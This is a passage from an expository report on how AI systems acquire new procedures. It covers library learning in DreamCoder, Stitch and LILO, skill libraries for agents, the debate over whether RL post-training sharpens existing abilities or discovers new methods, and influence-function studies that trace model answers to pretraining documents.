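The first term penalises large libraries, and the second favours functions that shorten many solutions. The algorithm can't compare all possible libraries, so it keeps adding the best available function until no addition helps.

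### When a new function pays for itself

Suppose a language has 8 primitives, all equally likely. Choosing one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so a fragment of six symbols takes 18 bits each time it appears, or 180 bits if it appears once in each of ten programs. If the solver defines the fragment as a function, it spells out those 18 bits only once. The language now has 9 symbols, so each call takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The definition and ten calls together take about 50 bits, which is 130 fewer than before.

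The ninth symbol also lengthens the encoding of every other symbol in the programs by 0.17 bits. If the ten programs contain more than 766 other symbols, this increase outweighs the saving. A two-symbol fragment used only once is never worth defining, because it takes 6 bits written out, and the definition and one call take 9.17.

Shorter solutions are also easier to find. Suppose a solution consists of the six-symbol fragment and six other symbols. In the old language, which has 8 symbols, there are about 69 billion candidates of that length (8¹²). Adding the fragment as a ninth symbol shortens the solution to seven symbols, which reduces the number of candidates to about 4.8 million (9⁷).

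But a six-symbol solution that doesn't use the fragment is now one of 531,441 strings (9⁶), about twice as many as before. A library therefore speeds up search on problems that resemble the old ones and slows it down on others. DreamCoder's neural network compensates by steering the search away from functions unlikely to help.

### What DreamCoder learned

In the list tasks, DreamCoder used functions it had added to its library to build new ones. It first learned a function that keeps only the items that meet a condition. It used this to write one that finds the largest number in a list, and then one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by finding the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This solution has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate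 that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

A typical text-editing task is to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and do the same for other names. DreamCoder trained on 128 such tasks and was tested on 108 problems from a programming competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

It also searched numerical data for 60 laws and identities from physics, starting with arithmetic and a few functions for handling lists. It found 93% of them after building functions for vectors. One function it added expressed the general form of an inverse-square law, which it then used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. This was much easier than the historical discoveries, since the researchers had already chosen the right quantities and supplied clean data for each law.

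DreamCoder solved more new tasks than versions the researchers built that added each complete solution to the library without compressing anything. This suggests that extracting the pieces that solutions share matters, beyond storing the solutions themselves. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.79 between the number of tasks solved and the depth of the library, meaning how many layers of functions are built on other functions. This is weaker evidence, because both rise as training goes on.

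### Is every invention just a composition?

DreamCoder builds every function it adds from ones it already had. In one experiment, it started with a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a way for a function to call itself. These primitives are universal, so any procedure a computer can run can be written as a composition of them, and inventing a procedure seems to be just composing them. Wiggins's result that changing the rules is a search through sets of rules poses much the same problem for transformational creativity.

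Ellis and colleagues accept that the starting language could in principle express all of DreamCoder's programs, but reply that many would be so long that the solver would never find them. A solver can't use a program that would take 10⁷² years to find. Inventing a procedure therefore lets the solver find programs that it could already express but couldn't have found in practice.

Logic has a precise parallel in lemmas, which are statements proved along the way for later use. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved that one can rewrite any proof in standard first-order logic without lemmas, so they add nothing to what is provable. But some of the rewritten proofs are too long for anyone to write down. Similarly, in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, a learner stores concepts and reuses them as if they were primitives, which matters most when the learner has limited resources.

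The reply is convincing, but it makes invention depend on the solver's speed. A computer can check 262,144 short candidates in moments, so defining the six-symbol fragment barely extends what it can find. A person checking one candidate per second would need three days without a break. The same addition can therefore be an important invention for one solver and a convenience for another, even if both have the same repertoire. There is also no particular amount of saved search at which composition becomes invention.

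The collapse argument also requires the primitives to be universal. Arithmetic and roots aren't, and Abel's proof shows that Jerrard's operation is not a composition of them. But arithmetic alone can approximate the solution of x⁵ + x = 3 to any desired accuracy if steps can be repeated as often as necessary.

### Stitch and LILO

DreamCoder's abstraction step needs a great deal of memory and time when the programs are long. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present a faster method called Stitch. Suppose three programs contain these expressions:

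- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

All three contain the pattern 3 + α × β, where α and β stand for the parts that differ. Stitch builds such patterns from the top down, starting with an empty slot and filling in one part at a time. Filling a slot can only reduce the number of places where a pattern fits, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version of the pattern could save. It abandons the pattern if that is less than the best saving found so far. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and found libraries of comparable quality. Unlike DreamCoder, it doesn't rewrite programs first, so it can miss shared pieces that only rewriting would expose.

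Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) combined Stitch with a language model in *LILO*. The model, OpenAI's Codex, writes programs from English descriptions of the tasks, a conventional search looks for more, and Stitch extracts shared functions. Newer language models then give each function a name and a short description. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved over three runs. (The DreamCoder in the table is a variant that also uses the descriptions of the tasks.)

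| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Language model and unnamed library | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model and named library | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO (language model, search and named library) | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

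Adding functions without descriptive names made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. The model relies on names to work out what code does, and a label like "fn_42" doesn't describe the function. Descriptive names helped with two kinds of task, but the model still did no better than it had without a library.

The fairest test of the library is to compare LILO with the language model and search alone. The library added less than one percentage point on text and scene tasks. It added 11 points on drawing tasks, but LILO's results there had a standard deviation of 22 points, so the gain could easily be luck. The library was far more useful to a search that had no language model. Going from the starting primitives to LILO's final libraries raised the share of tasks this search solved from 22% to 64% for text, from 29% to 93% for scenes and from 1% to 41% for drawing.

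A likely reason for the difference is that the language model had already learned much of what the library contained. For example, LILO's library gained a function for "a, e, i, o or u", which the system named "vowel_regex" and reused to define consonants. A blind search would have to consider 26⁵ combinations of letters, nearly 12 million, to find it. The language model had learned about vowels in training, so it only had to retrieve the concept to add a function that was new to the library. A growing library therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has invented anything.

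### Libraries of lemmas

Lemmas can be reused across proofs, much as functions can be reused across programs. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) note in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* that large collections of computer-checked proofs contain millions of small proved statements, of which mathematicians name and reuse only a tiny fraction. They scored these statements by estimated usefulness and made the best ones, up to millions of them, available for new proofs. Combined with a learned filter that selected the relevant lemmas, this significantly improved automated proving. The filter narrows the search, as DreamCoder's neural network does, because a prover that had to consider every lemma at every step would make no progress.

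The evidence from provers that use language models is mixed. LEGO-Prover keeps a growing library of lemmas, but *DreamProver* (2026) reports that a later analysis found no clear evidence that LEGO-Prover reused them effectively or did better with the same amount of computation.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) reports a more controlled test, on artificial theorems built from lemmas that earlier theorems established. The system proved 19.8% of them when its library could grow and 7.3% when the researchers emptied the library before each theorem. This shows that the system can reuse its own results, though the researchers arranged the theorems so that reuse would help.

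In another test, *ProofEvolve* used a fixed library of 5,546 proofs that a language model had written. Showing the model relevant proofs from it raised the share of theorems it proved from 49.5% to 53.4%, while random proofs raised it only to 49.6%. In 351 cases, the model succeeded with relevant proofs but not without them. In 92% of these, its proof was not a word-for-word copy of any it had seen, though it could still have been a stored proof with small changes.

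A lemma is easier to reuse if the solver generalizes it first and can tell when it applies. *CircuitProver* (2026) describes a system that does both when proving computer circuits correct. Before storing a theorem, the system removes details such as the names of signals in the original circuit. It also keeps a second library that records when and how to use the theorem. Most people who had read the fortress story lacked this knowledge of when and how to use what they had learned.

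### Agents that write their own skills

Many agents, which are systems in which a language model operates other software, now keep libraries of "skills". *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces the idea to systems from 2023 such as Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft and saves working code for later use. In 2025, researchers extended it to agents that browse the web and write software. By 2026, many skills came as packages of instructions and programs built around a file called SKILL.md. The word has become vague because people also use it for written lessons and records of past attempts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines skills more narrowly as reusable procedural artifacts that coordinate an agent's tools and memory.

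A language model can keep a method that it would otherwise lose at the end of a conversation by saving it in a file and reading the file next time. The model and the file together then have a new procedure, even though the model alone doesn't.

However, a skill file doesn't show where the method came from. A person may have written it, or the model may have written down something it learned in training, as with the vowels. Research on skills has paid limited attention to this. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly take the content of skills as given or evaluate skills only after they exist.

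### Thirty-two million subroutines

Reasoning Memory, the system from *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, has a far larger library than any of these systems but invents nothing. Its builders had a language model split each solution in a public collection, itself written by language models, into about ten smaller questions, each with a short description of how to answer it. This produced 32 million subroutines. When a model starts on a new problem, a prompt makes it begin its thinking with a search query. The model then makes separate attempts guided by different subroutines, and the system keeps the attempts in which the model seems most confident, which in practice are the shortest.

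Part of the 19.5% average improvement over models without the lookup comes from making more attempts and selecting among them. The improvement was 8.9% over models that also made more attempts and selected among them, but without subroutines. Splitting the solutions into pieces seems to have helped a little, since a model's average accuracy on three tests fell from 44.9% to 43.1% when the builders stored one summary per solution instead.

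DreamCoder needed only about twenty new functions for its list tasks, and it found them by searching its own solutions for shared pieces. Reasoning Memory doesn't do this search, and solving a problem adds nothing to its store. The models that use it retrieve methods from solutions that other models wrote.

The library view needs a further condition, because a pupil who copies a method from the board adds a reusable step to her library without inventing it. To count as an inventor, the solver must find the method on its own, as DreamCoder does by searching for solutions and extracting what they share.

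### Where do the primitives and the problems come from?

Library learning explains how a solver builds new functions, but the solver must start with some functions and some problems. People chose DreamCoder's primitives and built in its search and its preference for short descriptions. The regress of rules implies that every solver must start with something, but not how much. Starting with very little takes a lot of computation. DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises when it started from the basic Lisp operations. Ellis and colleagues would rather build in more, which they compare to the basic knowledge of objects, agents and space that children begin life with.

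Researchers also chose the problems, which largely determine what the library will contain. DreamCoder learned to draw polygons and spirals because its practice pictures were full of them. It rediscovered map from the 20 exercises, but those exercises resemble the ones teachers use to introduce programming, so some of the credit belongs to whoever selected them. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that people can also set their own problems, out of curiosity or as a step towards a harder one, whereas DreamCoder can't.

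### Concepts that compress nothing yet

A solver that scores functions by how much they shorten past solutions will reject any concept it hasn't used yet. In the example with 8 primitives, a six-symbol function with no uses takes 18 bits to define and increases the number of bits needed for every other symbol. But people sometimes adopt a concept because they expect to need it.

In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes, using operations such as overlapping two patterns or inverting one. Participants could save any pattern they made as a "helper" to reuse later. In the first experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, so participants could do well by choosing helpers that shortened past solutions. In the second, the patterns came in groups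 of four that shared a hidden component. A participant who guessed this component from the first pattern in a group could save it before it had shortened any solution.

The researchers then measured how much the helpers shortened the solutions to the whole series, including patterns still to come. In the second experiment, people's helpers shortened the solutions more than helpers created by GPT-5.2 or by an algorithm modelled on DreamCoder's. The researchers conclude that people choose helpers with future tasks in mind.

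The comparison may overstate people's advantage over the algorithm, though, and one person working alone might not have beaten it. The researchers pooled the helpers that their 30 participants saved most often, which filters out individual mistakes, and compared them with the choices of a single run of the algorithm.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues propose extending the objective to cover expected future solutions as well as those found so far. This allows for concepts that have no uses yet, but the solver has to predict which problems it will meet, and they don't offer a model of how people do that. They also prove that finding the single helper that best compresses a given set of programs, which requires no prediction, is NP-complete even for programs with a very simple structure, so practical solvers will probably have to rely on shortcuts.

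Guessing what the next three patterns will share is also much easier than foreseeing the uses of a new kind of number. In 1545, Gerolamo Cardano multiplied two expressions containing the square root of −15, got 40, and called the result as refined as it was useless. Physicists and engineers now use such numbers routinely.

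## Whether training can give a language model a procedure it did not have

DreamCoder gets new procedures by solving problems and keeping what worked. RL post-training does something similar to a language model by making its successful attempts more probable. Researchers agree that a model can learn a procedure from text that contains it, but they disagree about whether it can learn one through RL alone, where the only solutions available are the model's own. Some think RL only sharpens a model, so that it produces more reliably what it could already produce with luck. Others think RL can also lead the model to discover new methods.

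### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RL-trained models with their base models (the same models before RL) on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds.

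The table shows how this happened to Qwen2.5-7B during one training run on competition mathematics.

| RL steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

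Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model had solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, a base model solved 23. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those.

They then asked how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured this by perplexity, which for a solution of T tokens is

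exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P(token)),

where P(token) is the probability the base model gives each token after reading the problem and the preceding tokens. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text likely. The RL-trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical solutions, so Yue and colleagues concluded that these ways of reasoning were already in the base model.

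The perplexity evidence is weak because it covers two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, and because an average over tokens can hide a single unlikely step. A decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%. The comparison of solved problems is much more convincing.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that adding a small amount of imitation to RL raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that a model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts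 and 10 that it narrowly failed to solve in 256, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with RL. But the models could have learned the new methods from the teacher.

### What counts as already there

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues grant that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) mentions a theoretical argument that RL can't raise the probability of a text if that probability is zero. This argument is correct but rules out very little if no text has exactly zero probability.

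Whether RL gave a model a new procedure depends on how improbable the solution was before training. Ellis and colleagues' reply about DreamCoder applies here too, since a solver can't use a program that it could express but would never find. If RL raised the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, it would be odd to say that the model could solve the problem all along.

Pass@k is also an imperfect gauge of which methods a model has, because a wrong argument can end in the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest problems that a base model solved on one school-level test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. But one of the two AIME solutions that they print as correct makes two arithmetic errors, which cancel to give the right answer, 73. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then gets 805 instead of 905 for another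 sum. Its method is right, so it still supports the claim that the base model had the method. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter score that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that RL does encourage correct reasoning.

The total number of problems a model can solve can hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL, while a larger number of others became unsolvable. Some of this must be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The effect of RL also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026),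 RL only sharpened a model already trained on solutions to the same questions, but it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained model.

Some gains from RL have nothing to do with methods. A base model may fail because it reaches its token limit, and RL may only train it to finish in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got them all wrong. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a method, but even by this measure, RL rarely extended what the models could solve.

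### Wider coverage from old strategies

A rise or fall in pass@k doesn't show whether a model learned something new. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1024 fell on much of the mathematics but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved.

Cheng and colleagues explain both changes with a model in which a solver picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out, and RL changes only how often the solver picks each strategy. Suppose only one strategy works on a problem, and the solver picks it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is then about 10%. If RL raises the probability to 1 in 100, success becomes nearly certain, although the list hasn't changed. If RL instead makes a rare but necessary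 strategy even rarer, coverage shrinks.

They also sorted each model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 attempts per question. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the RL-trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 attempts.

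The base model used binary search on another question in the study, so this wasn't the discovery of a new method. The model had the method but didn't apply it here, like the people who had read the fortress story. A strategy that the model uses 5% of the time would also be absent from all sixteen attempts about 44% of the time.

### From no successes to nearly all

A clearer test needs problems whose solutions can't have been in the training text. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote such problems for DELTA, the successor to OMEGA. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour. A "painter" adds a colour at the end. The solver writes the factory as text, in a notation Sun and colleagues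 invented.

In the HAS puzzles, the factory has to accept any robot whose tape contains a certain sequence anywhere, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a pass@128 of zero on the 100 test puzzles, meaning that it failed every one of at least 128 attempts at each. That is at least 12,800 failures, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

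RL that rewarded only complete solutions got nowhere, for a reason that Cai and colleagues spell out. A common RL method, GRPO, draws a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt the score

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more probable and the others less so. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets about 1.73 and the failures get −0.58. If all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

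Sun and colleagues got around this by rewarding each factory for the share of test tapes it handled correctly. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts completely right. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. The researchers call this grokking, a term for when a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to generalize. They saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family.

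The model also mastered HAS after a different kind of preparation, in which it practised basic puzzles and then REGEX puzzles, where it had to decide whether a tape matched a pattern. It did not master HAS when it practised COMPR puzzles instead, where it had to read the colours as binary digits and decide whether the number was large enough. REGEX and COMPR puzzles are about equally difficult, but only REGEX shares its main steps with HAS, so the result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements rather well.

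### How far the skill transferred

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with another task, writing programs that predict where balls will be after bouncing inside polygons. They trained the model on six basic types of scene, such as a rotating box or a moving one. It learned abruptly here too, around step 200.

| Test | Complete solutions after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic scenes, as practised | 70% to 85% |
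| Easy scenes | 50% to 75% |
| Medium scenes | 15% to 50% |
| Hard scenes | under 10% |
| Two practised features combined | 60% to 70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

The combined scenes had been almost impossible for the model before RL, so the result is much better than OMEGA's on combined mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that one can combine simulations by merging pieces of code, but that the mathematics problems required a new line of thought.

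They interpret the failure on periodic motion as an inability to find a new kind of solution, but it may be a failure to generalize an old one. A simulator that handled every collision correctly would get a periodic path right without detecting that it was periodic. The near-zero scores suggest that the model's programs worked only for ordinary collisions.

### Solving forwards and backwards

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman), the study in which RL did not get a model to start composing without two-part examples, also directly tested whether RL produces new strategies. It used arithmetic on 11 numbers, with arbitrary symbols in place of the digits. In some problems, the model gets a number and a list of operations and must find the result. In others, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number, as in 3x + 5 = 2.

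One can solve either type forwards or backwards. For 3x + 5 = 2, working forwards means building up the expression 3x + 5 and solving the equation at the end, while working backwards means undoing the operations. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, using problems with two to five operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

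| Strategies taught | Find the result, before RL | Find the result, after RL | Find the start, before RL | Find the start, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Overall, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the models that knew both strategies passed 95%. Before RL, the models that knew both had picked a strategy at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, they learned to work forwards to find results and backwards to find starting numbers. They then took longer to become more accurate at carrying out the strategy they had picked. The researchers saw no new strategy appear in any of the models.

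RL improved the strategies themselves only when the practice problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning. After RL on problems with two to five operations, the backward-only models did worse on the longer problems, falling from 24.5% to 18.4% overall.

The models' failure to invent the missing strategy is weaker evidence than it seems that training can't produce a new procedure. With 11 possible answers, blind guessing succeeds 9% of the time, and the forward-only models found the starting number only 11% of the time. Most of the rewards on those problems must have gone to lucky guesses, which gave RL nothing useful to reinforce. The underlying Qwen model's training data also very likely included the "undo" method in ordinary algebra. If so, 20 passes through forward solutions suppressed a method the model had already learned, and RL didn't restore it.

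### Why the outcomes differ

The reward is probably the most important difference. Sun and colleagues found that a model learned nothing when they rewarded only complete solutions from the start, but that the same model learned to solve all of the same puzzles after a period of partial credit. Neither *Select and Improve* nor Yue and colleagues' own training runs gave partial credit for getting closer to an answer.

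The effect of RL also depends on the strategies a model starts with. If the model already has a good strategy, using it more brings quick rewards, so training does little to encourage others. This may explain why RL on familiar mathematics mostly sharpens existing abilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a current consensus that RL sharpens abilities where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. "Consensus" seems premature, since *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) still calls the matter an active debate and notes that nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and coding.

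Long training gives rare successes more chances to occur. If Sun and colleagues had stopped 400 steps after the warm-up, they would have reported a failure. The model made 768 attempts per step, or about 345,000 during the plateau alone. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the runs in *Select and Improve* lasted 500 to 1,000 steps. Those runs made at most 256 attempts per step and penalized the model for moving away from its original probabilities, which Sun and colleagues did not do. Yue and colleagues found that adding such a penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty may well discourage discovery.

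### A new procedure or old parts?

Sun and colleagues print one of the model's failed attempts at the BRRR puzzle from before RL. It already contains the main idea, a finite automaton that tracks how much of BRRR it has seen, and it lists the states. The notation is wrong because it leaves out the word that marks each state as a puller. The logic is also wrong because the factory rejects the robot as soon as a colour doesn't fit, so it would accept BRRR only at the front of the tape. The attempt also describes BBRRR as accepted, although its own rules reject a second B.

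After RL, the model wrote the same automaton with the right notation and the right response to a mismatch. When a second B follows the first, it may be the start of BRRR, so the factory stays in the state for "one B seen". This is the standard textbook automaton for finding a sequence in a text, and the model may well have been able to write it in Python before RL. Sun and colleagues don't report testing this. Notation can't have been the only obstacle, though, because complete solutions were still extremely rare after the partial-credit stage, when the model had presumably already learned to write factories that run.

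By the definition used here, I think RL did give the model a procedure. The model couldn't solve these puzzles in any realistic number of attempts, and nobody showed it a solution, yet after training it had a method that worked on puzzles it hadn't practised. "Sharpening" is too weak a word for that change. But the method is an old idea fitted to a new notation, with one faulty part repaired, so it is an invention only in the modest sense that the model combined existing parts and kept the result.

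The same training failed on a puzzle that needs a less familiar idea. In PREPEND, the factory has to put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape, but painters can add colours only at the end. If the tape contains only red and blue, one solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by B and R, and then move colours one at a time from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. Removing the marker leaves BR at the front. Even with partial credit, the model never produced a complete solution. A half-right factory for HAS still sorts many tapes correctly, but a factory that carries out half of this trick gets almost every tape wrong, so partial credit would hardly have favoured it over one that was far from a solution.

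## What training data and internal mechanisms reveal about how an answer was produced

Outsiders can't check whether the automaton for the BRRR puzzle was in the model's training data. Researchers with access to a model's training data can estimate which documents contributed to an answer, and others study what happens inside the network while it produces an answer.

### Tracing an answer to documents

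The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

1. Take the model's answer to a question, and work out how its probability would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly.
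2. Take a training document, and work out which way training on it moves those numbers.
3. Correct for the rest of the training data, because some changes to the numbers would make the model much worse at everything else.
4. Combine these to estimate how much more probable the answer would become if the document had slightly more weight in training.

As a formula,

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x),

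where f is the logarithm of the answer's probability and L(x) is the model's error on the document. The gradient ∇ lists the rates of change with respect to each internal number, and the Hessian H describes how the overall training error curves as those numbers change.

Suppose the whole model is one number, θ, trained on 2, 4 and 9 to minimise the average of (θ − x)²/2. Training gives the mean, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1, so extra weight ε on the 9 raises θ by about 4ε. Removing the 9 takes away its weight of one third, so the estimate is 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. Retraining without the 9 gives 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The estimate moves in the right direction but falls short, because it assumes that the effect of a tiny change in weight scales up proportionally to a large one. Removing one document among millions is a much smaller change, but a language model's training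 error is also far less regular than the one in this example.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues used an approximation to H called EK-FAC to make the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Documents that show the method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The smaller model did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Laura Ruis writes in a post about the study that she had expected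 to find the models relying on remembered answers.

The researchers looked for each answer in the 500 documents that most influenced it. For factual questions that the models got right, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. They even counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

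Missing data can't fully explain the low figures for sums. For 13 of the 20 sums, a wider search found answers to individual steps in documents that ranked lower. One highly ranked document contained a needed step, 5 − 3 = 2, but it was a worksheet on the order of operations and ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums. It probably mattered because it showed how to deal with brackets. For slopes and equations, however, the wider search found answers to only three steps, so most of those answers may have been absent from the sample.

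A document that teaches a method should help with every problem of that type, whatever the numbers. Ruis and colleagues therefore compared the influence scores of all 5 million documents for one question with their scores for another. The average correlation between factual questions was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. The average correlation between slope questions was 0.32 for the smaller model.

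Some of this comes from layout. Two slope answers whose steps differed only in the numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while another pair with different line breaks had 0.55. The researchers also included control questions that look mathematical but require no reasoning, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. For each question type, the table shows how many pairs had a higher correlation than any question of that type had with a control question. Each type had 20 questions, and so 190 pairs.

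| Task | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations (ax + b = c). The study therefore offers little evidence about those problems, and its best evidence is about slope problems.

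Many of the documents that influenced the slope answers contain the method itself. The formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), written as mathematics or as code, appears in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were more than ten times as common near the top of the rankings for mathematical questions as in the training data. But code was also overrepresented among documents that made the answers *less* probable, and among those that influenced the answers to the control questions. So code clearly affects these answers, but it might do so without teaching the models to reason.

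### Which kind of retrieval?

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach is "unlike retrieval", by which they mean what this report calls recall. Their evidence that it differs from recall is fairly strong. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) lists three meanings of memorization: copying text word for word, depending on particular training examples, and failing to generalize. Ruis and colleagues' results count against the second for mathematics problems, since the models relied less on any single document for those than for facts.

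But a model that learned the slope formula and applies it to new points is retrieving a procedure. The study can't distinguish this from composition, because the influential documents often contain the whole method. Even if two documents each contained half of a method, their influence scores wouldn't show whether the model joined the halves when it was given the problem or had already joined them in training. The researchers also chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the models probably didn't have to find a new arrangement. They found no sign that documents about one type of problem helped with another, for example that documents about equations helped with slopes.

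### How far to trust the scores

The 2.5 billion tokens are only a sample of the pretraining data. The documents that mattered most for the mathematics could be rare ones outside that sample, and they could contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, but they can't rule it out. They also left out the effects of fine-tuning and treated the network's attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.

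Ruis and colleagues found that when the two models answered the same question, the correlation between their influence scores averaged only 0.02, although both had learned from the same data. This result is hard to interpret. Ruis and colleagues connect it with a finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract relation to the text, but noise in the scores would also produce it. It can't be all noise, though, since six of the documents with a slope method reached the top 100 for both models.

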